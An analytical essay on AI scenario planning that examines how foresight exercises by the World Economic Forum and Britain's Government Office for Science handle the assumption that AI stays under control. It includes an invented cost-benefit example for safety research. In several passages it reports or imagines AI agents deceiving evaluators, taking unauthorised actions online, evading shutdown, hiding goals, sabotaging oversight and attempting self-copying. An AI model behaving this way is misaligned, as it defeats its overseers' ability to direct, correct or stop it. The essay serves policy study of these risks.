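# What AI foresight leaves out when it assumes AI stays under control

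## Scenario planning and the assumption that AI stays under control

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures. Governments and firms use it to test their plans, and its practitioners stress that it does not predict. In recent years ministries, international organisations and think tanks have applied it to artificial intelligence, often by writing scenarios. Each scenario describes the world in, say, 2030, based on a different guess about how fast the technology improves, who owns it and what happens to workers. A ministry can then ask how its skills budget or industrial policy would fare in each one.

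Some of these exercises describe only futures in which AI systems do what their operators intend and people can correct or stop them. This premise, which may go unstated, is the controllability assumption. It doesn't imply that AI will be harmless, since a government could control every system in the country and still face mass unemployment and widespread fraud. But it limits which harms the analysis can include, and so which policies look worth funding.

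### How a scenario exercise is made

Scenario planning begins with a list of drivers, which are things that might shape the outcome. For AI, these include chip supply, elections and public opinion, and there are always too many to use, so planners have to shorten the list. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its scenarios on advanced AI with 25 parameters and kept nine. Its analysts first asked whether a change in a parameter would alter a large decision, such as where billions in AI investment go. They then asked whether the parameter was more than a cause or consequence of others on the list. They dropped job loss at this second step because they thought it would follow largely from how autonomous AI systems become.

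The remaining factors are the critical uncertainties, which are both important and unpredictable. The ageing of Europe's workforce, for example, is important, but demographers can forecast it to 2030 quite well, so it belongs in the background of every scenario.

Each critical uncertainty becomes an axis, a scale between two extreme but plausible outcomes, and a scenario is a combination of positions on the axes. If only the extremes are used, two axes give four scenarios, and each further axis doubles the number. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes how the office's original 2023 set began with five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. The office checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The Centre for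 Future Generations treated its nine parameters as yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 combinations. It removed those its analysts found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into roughly ten types.

Each chosen combination then gets a narrative with enough detail about jobs, firms and hostile states for an official to imagine working in that world. The Government Office for Science leaves any UK policy response out of its narratives so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. It also assigns no probabilities to the narratives.

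Then the officials test their policies against each scenario in turn. A subsidy may look wise in a boom but foolish after a crash. A measure that seems worth taking in every scenario is called a "no-regret move". Such measures appeal to ministers, who can adopt them without having to predict which future will happen. But the test covers only the scenarios in the set, so whether a measure qualifies depends partly on which drivers never became an axis and which combinations somebody ruled out months earlier.

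### Three things "controllable" can mean

To vary control across scenarios, planners would have to define it. People use the word to mean at least three things: that a system behaves as intended, that people can correct or stop it, and that humans make the decisions.

The plainest form of control is intended behaviour, meaning that the system does what its operator wants. This can fail while the other forms hold. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence in Eurasia Review, describes such a case. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported on a cyber evaluation of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities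 to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. After institute staff detected unusual data transfers, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. But the agents did depart from what their operators wanted while people could still stop them and still made the decisions.

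The power to correct or stop a system can also fail on its own. The same article imagines a military logistics system that redirects shipments. An operator finds that the data are unreliable and suspends the system's authority. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the job keeps following that morning's orders, issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely. A system that carries on after being told to stop is also no longer doing what its operator intends, so the two meanings overlap here, but the remedies differ. Better training of the agent's aims would not have helped this operator, who needed a stop command that reached every delegated process.

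Human decision-making is the exception, because people can lose it even when every machine works properly. At an OECD forum in April 2023, the organisation's foresight unit gave experts a scenario in which companies automate the monitoring of staff and governments automate traffic enforcement, hospital triage and welfare payments. Michael Schönstein, then head of strategic foresight at the German labour ministry, thought the scenario described a massive policy failure, because machines would be optimising decisions with human values and judgement left out. His objection would apply even if all the systems worked as specified and any authority could switch its system off. One of the British scenarios for 2030 is similar, with generally safe systems and people out of the loop for most tasks.

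The controllability assumption is that AI systems behave as intended and that people can stop them. Participants in a scenario exercise can make this assumption and still ask who makes the decisions. If they don't ask, they will also miss gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made people necessary.

### The UN panel's definition of loss of control

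The most authoritative recent definition comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief published in September 2026 by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The brief covers an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is the panel's first thematic brief, though some press accounts, including the Hindustan Times's, call it the panel's first report. The panel's Preliminary Report came out in July.

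The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the brief's definition, under which people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. "Direct" corresponds to intended behaviour, and "constrain or stop" to the power to correct. The definition does not cover human decision-making, so a state that let an obedient AI system decide every welfare claim would not count as having lost control.

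The word "reliably" matters in the definition because operators who have halted one agent have not shown that they could halt the next. The panel likewise says that stopping the summer's incident is no assurance about more capable systems. The definition sets no time limit, but the opinion piece on defence does. Its author wants accountable people to be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an out-of-scope action within the time the mission requires. The Hindustan Times dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. An operator who notices six days after the event would seem to fail this stricter test, however well the clean-up went.

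In passages reproduced in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief also distinguishes ordinary error from misalignment. Ordinary error comes from missing knowledge, a misread request or a random slip, and engineers can often reduce it by making the system more competent. Misalignment means that a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. More competence can make misalignment worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. A scenario writer who treats control as one more kind of reliability will expect it to improve as capability improves, but for misalignment the opposite may be true.

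The panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that systems will stay controllable. Whether AI stays under control is therefore what scenario planning calls a critical uncertainty, a factor that matters a great deal and that nobody can forecast. A study that assumes control needs a reason, either that control is predictable after all or that it makes no difference to the study's question. The second reason is sometimes fair. A study of nurse recruitment over the next two years can probably leave out rogue agents, but a study of national AI strategy to 2030 would find that harder to justify.

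### How the assumption gets into an exercise

Scenario planners seldom state their assumption that AI will stay under control. In the simplest case, they make it by not using control as an axis. An exercise might have two axes, the pace of AI progress and the readiness of workers. Fast progress leads to a boom if workers are ready and to mass displacement if they are not, and slow progress leads to milder versions of each. All four futures are worth planning for, but none includes an AI system that ignores an instruction. A reader is unlikely to notice this, because control does not appear on the grid. The planners may have discussed control and set it aside as too technical or as another ministry's responsibility, but the grid would not show that they had.

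The British scenario Slow Burn mentions weak control but doesn't explore it. Its agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, and attackers can hijack them, yet the scenario scores 4 out of 5 for security and its plot is about slow growth. This does no harm in the British set, because another scenario there is about systems with concealed goals. In a set without such a scenario, readers would see the risk mentioned and might assume that somebody had tested the policies against it.

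Scenarios can also replace control with a broader axis. The Government Office for Science has one called "Security" ("Safety" in the 2023 version), which covers both whether AI will remain controllable and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. A world with obedient AI and widespread fraud could get the same middling score as a world with disobedient AI agents and few criminals, although the first mainly needs policing and the second mainly needs research on how to control the systems. An axis called "governance" would be even less specific. Its favourable end presumably means strong rules and cooperating states, which do not show that anyone knows how to make a very capable system follow the rules. The Centre for Future Generations avoids the problem by using separate parameters for guardrails against misuse, a binding international agreement, and a known method for making AI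 share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer give it accurate feedback. Its scheme can therefore at least represent a world that has the treaty but lacks the method.

The subtlest way to assume control is to leave out certain combinations of outcomes, as the same think tank did. Its analysts reasoned that if AI does not speed up AI research at least threefold, systems are less likely to become highly capable and agentic, so misalignment matters less. They therefore set aside the case in which neither the speed-up nor the alignment method arrives. This is reasonable for the most extreme dangers, but it builds in the assumption that control hardly matters in slower futures. Events in the summer of 2026 give some reason to doubt that. The agents that reached Hugging Face needed skill at a long cyber task and weak points in the systems meant to contain them, but it is far from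 clear that they also needed automated AI research.

### The risks that remain

Foresight that assumes AI stays under control can still predict serious harm, because the assumption doesn't rule out misuse, in which a person causes harm with an AI that does what that person wants. An obedient AI arguably suits a criminal better than a wilful one. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that advanced systems may let novices commit fraud, attack computer networks or misuse biotechnology. It also cited evidence that training a language model further after its initial training can make it up to 51% more persuasive, and that false claims are as persuasive as true ones.

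AI that stays under control could also cause job loss, though the extent is uncertain. At the OECD forum, Laurent Daudet, co-founder of the French AI company LightOn, argued that technology destroys jobs exponentially and creates them only linearly. The UN panel accepts that AI may displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital, but finds that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of the effect on labour markets. It points out that over 60% of the jobs of 2018 were new compared with 1945. Inequality between countries could arise under control too, because most states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

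Concentration of power requires someone to control AI, because a firm or government can only gain that kind of power from AI that obeys it. The panel puts the United States at 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China at 15%, and it fears that such concentration could enable authoritarian capture.

Bias is ordinary error in the panel's sense, even though a biased system often doesn't do what its operator wants. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", which no hospital intended. Better data can reduce such errors, and a hospital that notices one can stop using the tool the same day. The controllability assumption allows for faults like these, which people can find and correct, but excludes faults that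 resist correction.

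## How a fixed assumption removes risks and policies, with a worked example

When a foresight exercise has no axis for whether people will control AI, that omission can decide part of a government's budget without anyone in the ministry discussing the question. In the exercise with two axes, the pace of AI progress and the readiness of workers, AI stays under control in all four worlds. A colleague reads the narratives and lists the risks in them, such as job losses, fraud and dependence on foreign suppliers. An economist then works out how far each proposed policy would reduce the listed harms, and at what cost. Research on keeping AI systems under control would cost money but reduce none of those harms in any of the four worlds, so the team drops it.

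Everyone in this chain may have worked competently. The economist can't put a value on preventing a harm that the narratives don't contain, and the colleague who compiled the list had no reason to go beyond them. By the time the recommendations reach a minister, the decision that left the harm out is months old, and it was probably made to keep the grid simple.

Experiments on a similar problem suggest that readers may not fully allow for the risks a fixed assumption removes. The experiments used fault trees, diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed some people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, from a flat battery to vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems". Others saw the tree without several major branches. In one test, experienced mechanics estimated how many of 100 breakdowns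 each branch would explain. Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", but the main finding of *Fault Trees* was that people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, likewise report that the probability of a missing branch does not fully transfer to "all other".

The comparison with cars is imperfect because a minister who has read about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face may be quicker to ask about control than a mechanic is to ask about a missing ignition branch. But the mechanics knew cars far better than most officials know AI.

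Companies' safety policies may have a similar gap. These documents set out the tests a developer runs and the precautions it takes before releasing a powerful model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that current approaches "operate under the assumption of control" because they concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens after one. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. The policies have no explicit trigger or response for that case, so a company that follows them has no obvious reason to pay for people who could handle it.

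### An invented example

Economists often compare policies under uncertainty by their expected value. They take the policy's net benefit in each future, which is what it gains there minus what it costs, multiply it by the probability of that future, and add up the results:

expected value = sum over all futures of (probability of the future × net benefit in that future)

The figures below are fictional and show only how the calculation works. A ministry is considering three policies and three futures. Net benefits are measured against doing nothing, in arbitrary units.

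| Policy | Slow progress, AI controlled | Fast progress, AI controlled | Control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reskilling programme | +1 | +6 | −2 |
| Safety research | −2 | −2 | +28 |
| Reserve power to halt AI training | −3 | −3 | +47 |

Reskilling pays a little when AI progresses slowly and much more when many workers have to change jobs. If control fails, the programme doesn't earn back its cost. A failure of control would cost the country 100 units. Safety research costs 2 and would on average reduce that loss by 30, which gives the +28. The reserve power is a law that lets the government stop a company from training a more capable model in an emergency. It costs 3, for administration and lost investment, and would on average reduce the loss by 50.

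An exercise that assumes AI stays under control uses only the first two columns of figures. Safety research loses 2 under both slow and fast progress, so its expected value is −2 whatever probabilities the ministry gives them. The reserve power loses 3 in both, so its expected value is −3. Even excellent forecasts of AI progress would not change either result.

If control fails with probability p, the two controlled futures share the remaining 1 − p. The expected value of safety research is then −2 × (1 − p) + 28 × p, or −2 + 30p, which breaks even when p is 2/30, about 6.7%. If the ministry thinks failure is more likely than that, the research is worth doing. The reserve power has an expected value of −3 + 50p and breaks even at 6%.

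The value of the reskilling programme depends on how likely fast progress is. If the controlled futures are equally likely, the programme is worth 3.5 on average when control holds and −2 when it fails. Its expected value is then 3.5 − 5.5p, where p is the probability that control fails.

| Probability that control fails | Reskilling | Safety research | Reserve power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 |
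| 5% | 3.23 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10% | 2.95 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 2.40 | 4.00 | 7.00 |

At 10%, all three policies are worthwhile if the ministry judges each on its own. Including the extra future barely lowers the value of reskilling, which stays worthwhile until p reaches about 64%. A ministry that could fund only one of the three would still choose reskilling at 10%, and would switch to the reserve power at about 12%. So someone can take loss of control seriously and still think retraining workers should come first.

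*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for what an analyst misses by leaving such events out. The paper compares an analyst who systematically imagines catastrophes with one who relies on those that have already happened. For each imagined event, the second analyst understates the expected loss by (1 − π) × frequency × severity, where π is the chance that this analyst would have thought of the event anyway. In the invented example, a 10% chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 10, so an analyst with a one-in-five chance of thinking of the event unprompted would miss 8 on average. The formula measures this shortfall against the first analyst's estimate, so if that estimate is too high, the shortfall is too.

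Someone who writes a scenario report could reply that its advice to governments applies only if AI stays under control, and that other people can study the other cases. This is a fair division of work, and the condition has little effect on the estimated value of reskilling. However, it greatly lowers the estimated value of safety research, because it assumes that nobody will need the safeguards. The report can reasonably leave safeguards undiscussed, but if it ranks them below reskilling or leaves them off a list of national priorities, it has to repeat the condition beside the list.

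### Choosing without probabilities

An expected-value calculation needs probabilities, which scenario planners often decline to assign, as the Government Office for Science does. But the same reversal appears under a rule based on regret, which needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between the outcome you get and the best outcome you could have had in that future. Under this rule, you find each option's largest regret in any future, then pick the option for which it is smallest.

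A ministry can fund safety research or skip it. In the two controlled futures, skipping is the better choice, with a regret of 0 compared with 2 for funding, so the rule selects skipping when the set contains only those futures. Adding the future in which control fails raises the largest regret for skipping to 28, while the largest regret for funding stays at 2, so the rule selects funding. The choice about the reserve power reverses in the same way, with a largest regret of 47 for going without it and 3 for having it. The rule selects reskilling with or without the extra future.

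Least regret is easy to confuse with the "no-regret move", a measure worth taking in every scenario. The no-regret test is much harder for safeguards to pass. Safety research fails it even when the set includes a failure of control, because it still loses 2 in each controlled future. Fire insurance would fail too, since it loses money in every year without a fire. In the three-future example reskilling also fails, so the ministry would have no no-regret moves. Adding the missing future is therefore not enough if the team then recommends only no-regret moves.

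Climate economists use these rules because they too disagree about how the world works. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, the max-min rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, often leads to overly conservative decisions. To see why, suppose safety research in the invented example cost 20 units instead of 2 and still reduced the loss from a failure by 30. Under max-min the ministry would fund it, because the worst case improves from −100 to −90, even though the ministry would be 20 units worse off in every other future. Under least regret it would not, because its regret could reach 20 units if it funded the research but at most 10 if it didn't.

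Planners can also combine expected value with regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 model structures from the published literature. It uses expected value to average over uncertain parameters, and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the structures, which it treats as deeply uncertain. As the title indicates, guarding against the wrong model favoured faster emissions cuts. An AI study could similarly average over slow and fast progress, for which forecasters at least have trends, and use regret for whether control holds.

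The wider field is decision-making under deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, defines uncertainty as deep when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree, how actions lead to consequences and with what probability. RAND applies a method called robust decision making to such problems in water supply, energy and coastal protection. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of plausible futures. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, and then for changes that would help it survive them.

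This method can include cost-benefit analysis. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, suggests that analysts begin with a wide range of views and find out which of them most affect the ranking of the options. In the invented example, an analyst who did this would find that the ranking of safety research depends on the dispute over control, not the one over slow or fast progress, so officials would know to focus on control.

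More computing power won't add a variable that a model leaves out, however. If a model assumes that the AI always obeys, the AI will obey in every run. Assumption-based planning, which analysts developed for the US Army after the Cold War, deals with this problem more directly. Planners list the assumptions, stated or unstated, that would make a written plan fail if they proved false. They then ask which of these could fail within the plan's lifetime. This takes a few people and a document, and a ministry could do it with a finished scenario report.

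### When the safeguards would not pay

The example favours the safeguards partly because whoever invents the numbers can make it do so. For both safeguards, the break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss that the policy would avert if control failed:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss if control fails × share of the loss averted)

The share of the loss that a policy averts is easy to overlook, and there is little evidence for the 30% that the example assumes for safety research. At 10%, the research would break even only if the probability of losing control were at least 20%, and at 2% only if failure were certain. The reserve power works only if officials recognise an emergency in time, the company obeys the order, and nobody continues the same work abroad. If these conditions are seldom all met and the power averts 10% of the loss instead of 50%, its break-even probability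 rises from 6% to 30%. Halving the size of the loss doubles both of the original break-even probabilities, and multiplying it by ten brings them below 1%.

The two safeguards also overlap, since both reduce the same loss. If the ministry already has the reserve power, the loss is halved to 50. If research still averts 30% of what remains, it now saves 15 units instead of 30 and breaks even at a 13.3% chance of failure. At a 10% chance, the ministry should adopt the power and skip the research, even though each was worthwhile alone. But if research taught officials when to use the power, having the power could instead make the research more valuable. A ministry can't tell which case applies from a simple table of net benefits.

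Lowering a policy's cost makes it easier to justify in every version of the example. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that some policies would make AI meaningfully safer without significantly hindering innovation, and that governments should adopt these aggressively so that they can still make good decisions later. It calls this strategy "radical optionality" and accepts that other safety measures slow innovation. If the reserve power in the example cost 0.5 instead of 3, it would break even at 1%. That assumes the cheap version works as well as the expensive one, which is doubtful if the savings come from cutting the staff who would have to spot the emergency.

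### Very small probabilities and very large losses

The break-even formula can justify spending against any disaster, however improbable, if the loss is large enough. If the chance of losing control were one in a million, the research in the example would still be worth funding as long as it averted more than two million units of loss. An advocate who can't argue for a higher probability can describe a worse catastrophe instead, and nobody can check either number.

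Opponents can use the same tactic by claiming that the reserve power has a one-in-a-million chance of putting a tyrant in charge of all computing, with a loss of three million units. The formula will then favor rejecting the power. The least-regret rule is even more vulnerable because it ignores probability. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, safety research has an expected value of −1.97, but the rule still favors funding it.

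This objection justifies leaving out a future that planners have good reason to think is extremely unlikely. It doesn't apply to the invented example, where the question is whether the chance of failure is above or below about one in fifteen. It also doesn't excuse a team that never considered how likely that future was. The UN panel gives no probability for severe loss of control, so a planner who wants to treat it as one in a million has to justify that figure.

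Planners who add the missing future should expect some readers to overrate it. In the fault-tree experiments, people thought a cause more important when the researchers split it into two branches. In later experiments, people, including leading decision analysts, tended to start from equal probabilities for whatever categories they saw and adjust too little. An official who reads four scenarios, one of them about a failure of control, may therefore start by giving that failure a probability of about 25%. That is well above break-even in the example, and it would come from the layout of the report.

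Insurers offer one way to put limits on such numbers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how people long assumed that the worst terrorist attacks were uninsurable, which removed one of the main incentives to estimate the damage. In 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government shares extreme losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has also sent insurers a detailed scenario of a hypothetical attack and asked what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear plants came to more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4–7 million a year, and the essay proposes the same exercise for AI catastrophes.

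In that essay, Carpenter and his co-authors expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears as well as expose neglected ones. The existing programme is weak evidence of this for tiny probabilities, because it mainly asks insurers for the size of the loss, while the objection is about the probability. *Dark Speculation* proposes that one body write the catastrophe narratives and a separate group of underwriters estimate both the probability and the loss. Carpenter and colleagues see value in keeping the two groups independent and discuss what happens when the estimates are "hyperanxious", but they admit that an imagined catastrophe provides no check against reality. Their model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which may not hold if everyone has read the same alarming or reassuring accounts.

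### Policies with a second purpose

Some safeguards also help when control holds, so a plan that assumes control keeps part of them. Suppose the 2 units for safety research are split equally between two projects. The first makes AI systems more reliable, which earns 2 in the controlled futures because firms get better products. The second detects systems that hide their aims, which earns nothing unless control is in doubt. A ministry that considers only controlled futures will keep the first project and cut the second. Its published plan will still include AI safety, at half the budget, but readers won't be able to tell which project the ministry cut.

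## Two scenario reports for 2030 compared

In January 2026 the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* described four ways that AI could change work by 2030, depending on the pace of AI progress and the readiness of workers. In June the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which varies six things, including whether AI will remain controllable. Both came out before anyone knew of the break-in at Hugging Face.

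### Four futures for jobs

The World Economic Forum's first axis is progress in the capability and autonomy of AI, which can be incremental or exponential. The second axis is how many workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy.

In Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and workers are ready for it. Global growth approaches double digits, many occupations disappear, and some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees". In The Age of Displacement, AI advances just as fast but workers can't keep up. Technology performs more than half of all tasks, up from 22% in 2025, and unemployment spikes. In the Co-Pilot Economy, an investment bubble has burst, AI improves gradually, and trained workers use it as an assistant. In Stalled Progress, AI also improves gradually but skills are scarce, so a few firms and regions get most of the gains.

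Each future comes with a list of top risks and a list of advice for companies. Problems of control appear in three of the four.

| Future | Control problem among the top risks | Related advice |
|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Weakening control over AI agents and autonomous systems | Invest in AI governance leadership |
| The Age of Displacement | Over-reliance on agents, lack of oversight, too few people able to oversee AI | Keep human roles and decision rules that ensure oversight of critical processes |
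| Co-Pilot Economy | Over-reliance that reduces human judgement | Define which processes stay human; develop internal governance |
| Stalled Progress | None | None |

The Forum's advice for Supercharged Progress fits poorly with that scenario's risks. Its first recommendation is that companies redesign their business around networks of agents and "high-autonomy processes", yet this is the only scenario in which it expects control over agents to weaken. The Forum also calls for governance leadership, which may be meant to deal with this, but it doesn't explain what that would involve.

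In both of the fast futures, the Forum traces the control problem to people. Either the technology becomes too complex for firms to keep up with, or firms can't find enough skilled staff and so let agents make decisions with "limited to no oversight". A company could hope to solve either problem by hiring and training. None of the four narratives describes a well-staffed company whose system evades an order. The closest they come is to list "looming AGI risks" (risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) among investors' worries, without explanation.

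Control varies a little across the four futures, but only as a by-product of the two axes. More skilled workers oversee AI better, and slower AI progress reduces the need for oversight. A reader who accepts this will conclude that spending on reskilling also makes AI safer.

The Forum's measurements also leave out whether AI stays under control. It shows how eight indicators would change in each future, including unemployment, wage inequality, consumer confidence and the profit margins of large American companies. One is the share of businesses scaling up AI agents, which it puts at 23% today, but none measures how often those agents do something their operators didn't want. The report's opening chart, from a 2024 survey of more than 10,000 executives, covers eight possible effects of AI, such as displaced jobs (expected by 54%) and higher wages (12%). All eight concern jobs, prices, profits,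 competition, access or discrimination.

### What reaches the no-regret list

The closing chapter offers companies nine "no-regret" strategies, which the World Economic Forum says emerged from workshops and consultations with chief strategy officers and other experts. Four advise companies on staff: align technology and talent strategies, anticipate which skills they will need, prepare for different effects across occupations, and build teams in which older workers learn about AI from younger ones. Three concern the rollout of AI, through small experiments, investment in human–AI collaboration and agentic workflows, and partnerships with other organisations. The last two are to invest in data and to build a culture that trusts new technology.

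None of the nine recommendations is for companies to supervise their agents, limit what the agents may do, or keep the means to stop them. The chapter doesn't return to the advice on oversight in the Age of Displacement or the weakening control over agents in Supercharged Progress.

Some of the strategies would help indirectly. The strategy on trust includes "ethical guardrails" and transparency, which the Forum recommends to address bias and build accountability. A company that starts with its lowest-risk processes, as the Forum advises, will suffer less if an agent misbehaves, although the Forum's stated reason is to learn from failures that do little damage. For human–AI collaboration, the Forum recommends investing in "contextual judgement", which a supervisor of agents would need.

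The Forum doesn't explain how its workshops chose these nine, but they are roughly what you'd expect from looking for advice that recurs across the four futures. Three of the futures have advice about data infrastructure or standards, and data made the list. Explicit advice to ensure oversight and control appears under only one.

Oversight might have deserved a place even so. A company needs supervisors roughly in proportion to the agents it uses, so in Stalled Progress, where few companies run networks of agents, supervising them would cost most firms very little. Investing in agentic workflows seems more likely to cause regret in that future, because the first risk on its list is that companies overextend themselves on AI while the returns diminish. (The Forum still recommends some investment in human–AI workflows there.)

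In the chapter's introduction, "any scenario" means that the strategies should help companies whether AI speeds up or slows down, and whether the workforce "adapts quickly enough or lags behind". Those are the grid's two axes, so the promise covers only its four futures.

### Control in the British scenarios

In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. A security score of 1 means AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, nobody can fully explain their reasoning, and malfunctions and malicious use are severe and widespread. A score of 5 means systems act as intended and stay within human control, though criminals still misuse some of them.

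| Scenario | Capability | Security | Labour displacement | Control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | Agents sometimes surprise operators, with limited harm |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | Operators occasionally lose control, and some systems evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 2 | Systems generally act as intended, and people take part in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but agents do most cognitive work alone |
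| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 5 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

Slow progress doesn't guarantee control in this set. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but the best openly downloadable models have almost caught up with the private ones, and users can easily remove their safeguards. Rogue systems gather resources, run vast numbers of copies of themselves and cause service outages. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, set aside slow futures without a reliable alignment method. The British scenario is also imagined, so it isn't evidence that the think tank was wrong, but it lets officials test a policy against such a future.

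The Government Office for Science gives a reason wherever the Security score is high. In Augmented Growth, dangerous real-world incidents led to big advances in technical safety, and allied countries agreed on shared standards. In Transformation Economy, technical research made systems follow their operators' intentions more closely, though the office expects people to lose influence there even if systems stay secure. An official considering cuts to safety research can see from this that some of the better futures depend on such research. The Forum credits early investment in training, infrastructure and AI governance for the success of its Co-Pilot Economy, but doesn't explain why the agents follow instructions.

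The office also thinks that control affects jobs, which weakens the case for leaving control out of a study of employment. It expects employers to give less secure systems less autonomy and more human supervision, so those systems would displace fewer workers than secure ones. If that is right, the Forum's displacement forecasts partly depend on a variable that the Forum leaves out.

Take-Off complicates this reasoning, because its AI is both the least secure and the most disruptive to employment. In that scenario, employers hand work to systems that only seem safe. The effect on jobs presumably depends on how much employers trust AI, and a deceptive system could earn a great deal of trust.

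### Take-Off

In this scenario, AI progresses rapidly because it speeds up AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the American government and the leading American companies controls access to them. China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety to win the race.

During training, the leading system has acquired goals that include resisting human control, without its developers noticing. They dismiss the warnings and give it control over critical systems. It covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. People still sign off on important decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The economy grows as fast as it did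 in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The office's outlook to 2040 includes attacks on infrastructure, manipulation of powerful people and, in the most extreme case, a threat to human existence.

Some of the World Economic Forum's strategies look worse in this future. Putting agents into more workflows gives the hidden system more ways to act. Building trust in new technology is a mistake when people already trust it too much. Training workers to direct agents may only mean that more people approve recommendations they don't understand, whether or not the training works.

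But a company might not regret any of this. By 2030 a firm that adopted AI early has probably made money, and one firm's refusal would not have stopped the race. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the firm, whom companies normally ignore when they judge what they would regret. A government has to consider them, which is one reason to be careful about copying a no-regret list written for companies into a national strategy.

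### What fixing one axis would have cost

The earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), shows how the resulting scenarios depend on the number of axes. The office and its experts grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five large ones: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. These gave 32 combinations, which the team cut to 13 and then to 5.

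If the office had assumed that AI would be safe, only four axes would have varied, giving 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The office would have excluded every combination with unsafe AI before the experts voted, including the one behind a published scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI. In that scenario, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open-source models, and a mixture of accidents and misuse does serious harm.

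Advanced AI on a Knife Edge might have survived, because the office gave it 4 out of 5 for safety, even though its AI system may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In 2026 the office merged the two scenarios into Take-Off and lowered the safety score to 1. So even a team that rates scenarios for safety can reach different judgments about where a scenario belongs on the scale.

A third axis for control would have turned the Forum's four futures into eight, which is a lot to ask busy executives to read. The British team avoids this problem by writing narratives only for the combinations it chooses. A set of four or five narratives could include one in which control fails, but it would have to leave out another future that executives might want to see.

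The 2023 scenarios also separated control from misuse more clearly than the 2026 ones do. Their safety axis covered the AI systems themselves, including whether people could control them and interpret their reasoning, and whether the systems ran critical infrastructure. Misuse fell under the axis for the level and distribution of use. In 2026 the office moved malicious use into the Security axis, which now covers both control and misuse.

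Although safety is one of the axes of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science did not include strong safeguards among its "low regret" recommendations. The 2023 edition names three such areas: reducing bias, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. It does raise the question of slowing development so that regulators can keep up, but as a trade-off, giving the arguments on each side and leaving the choice to policymakers. Slowing development, like safety research, would fail a no-regret test.

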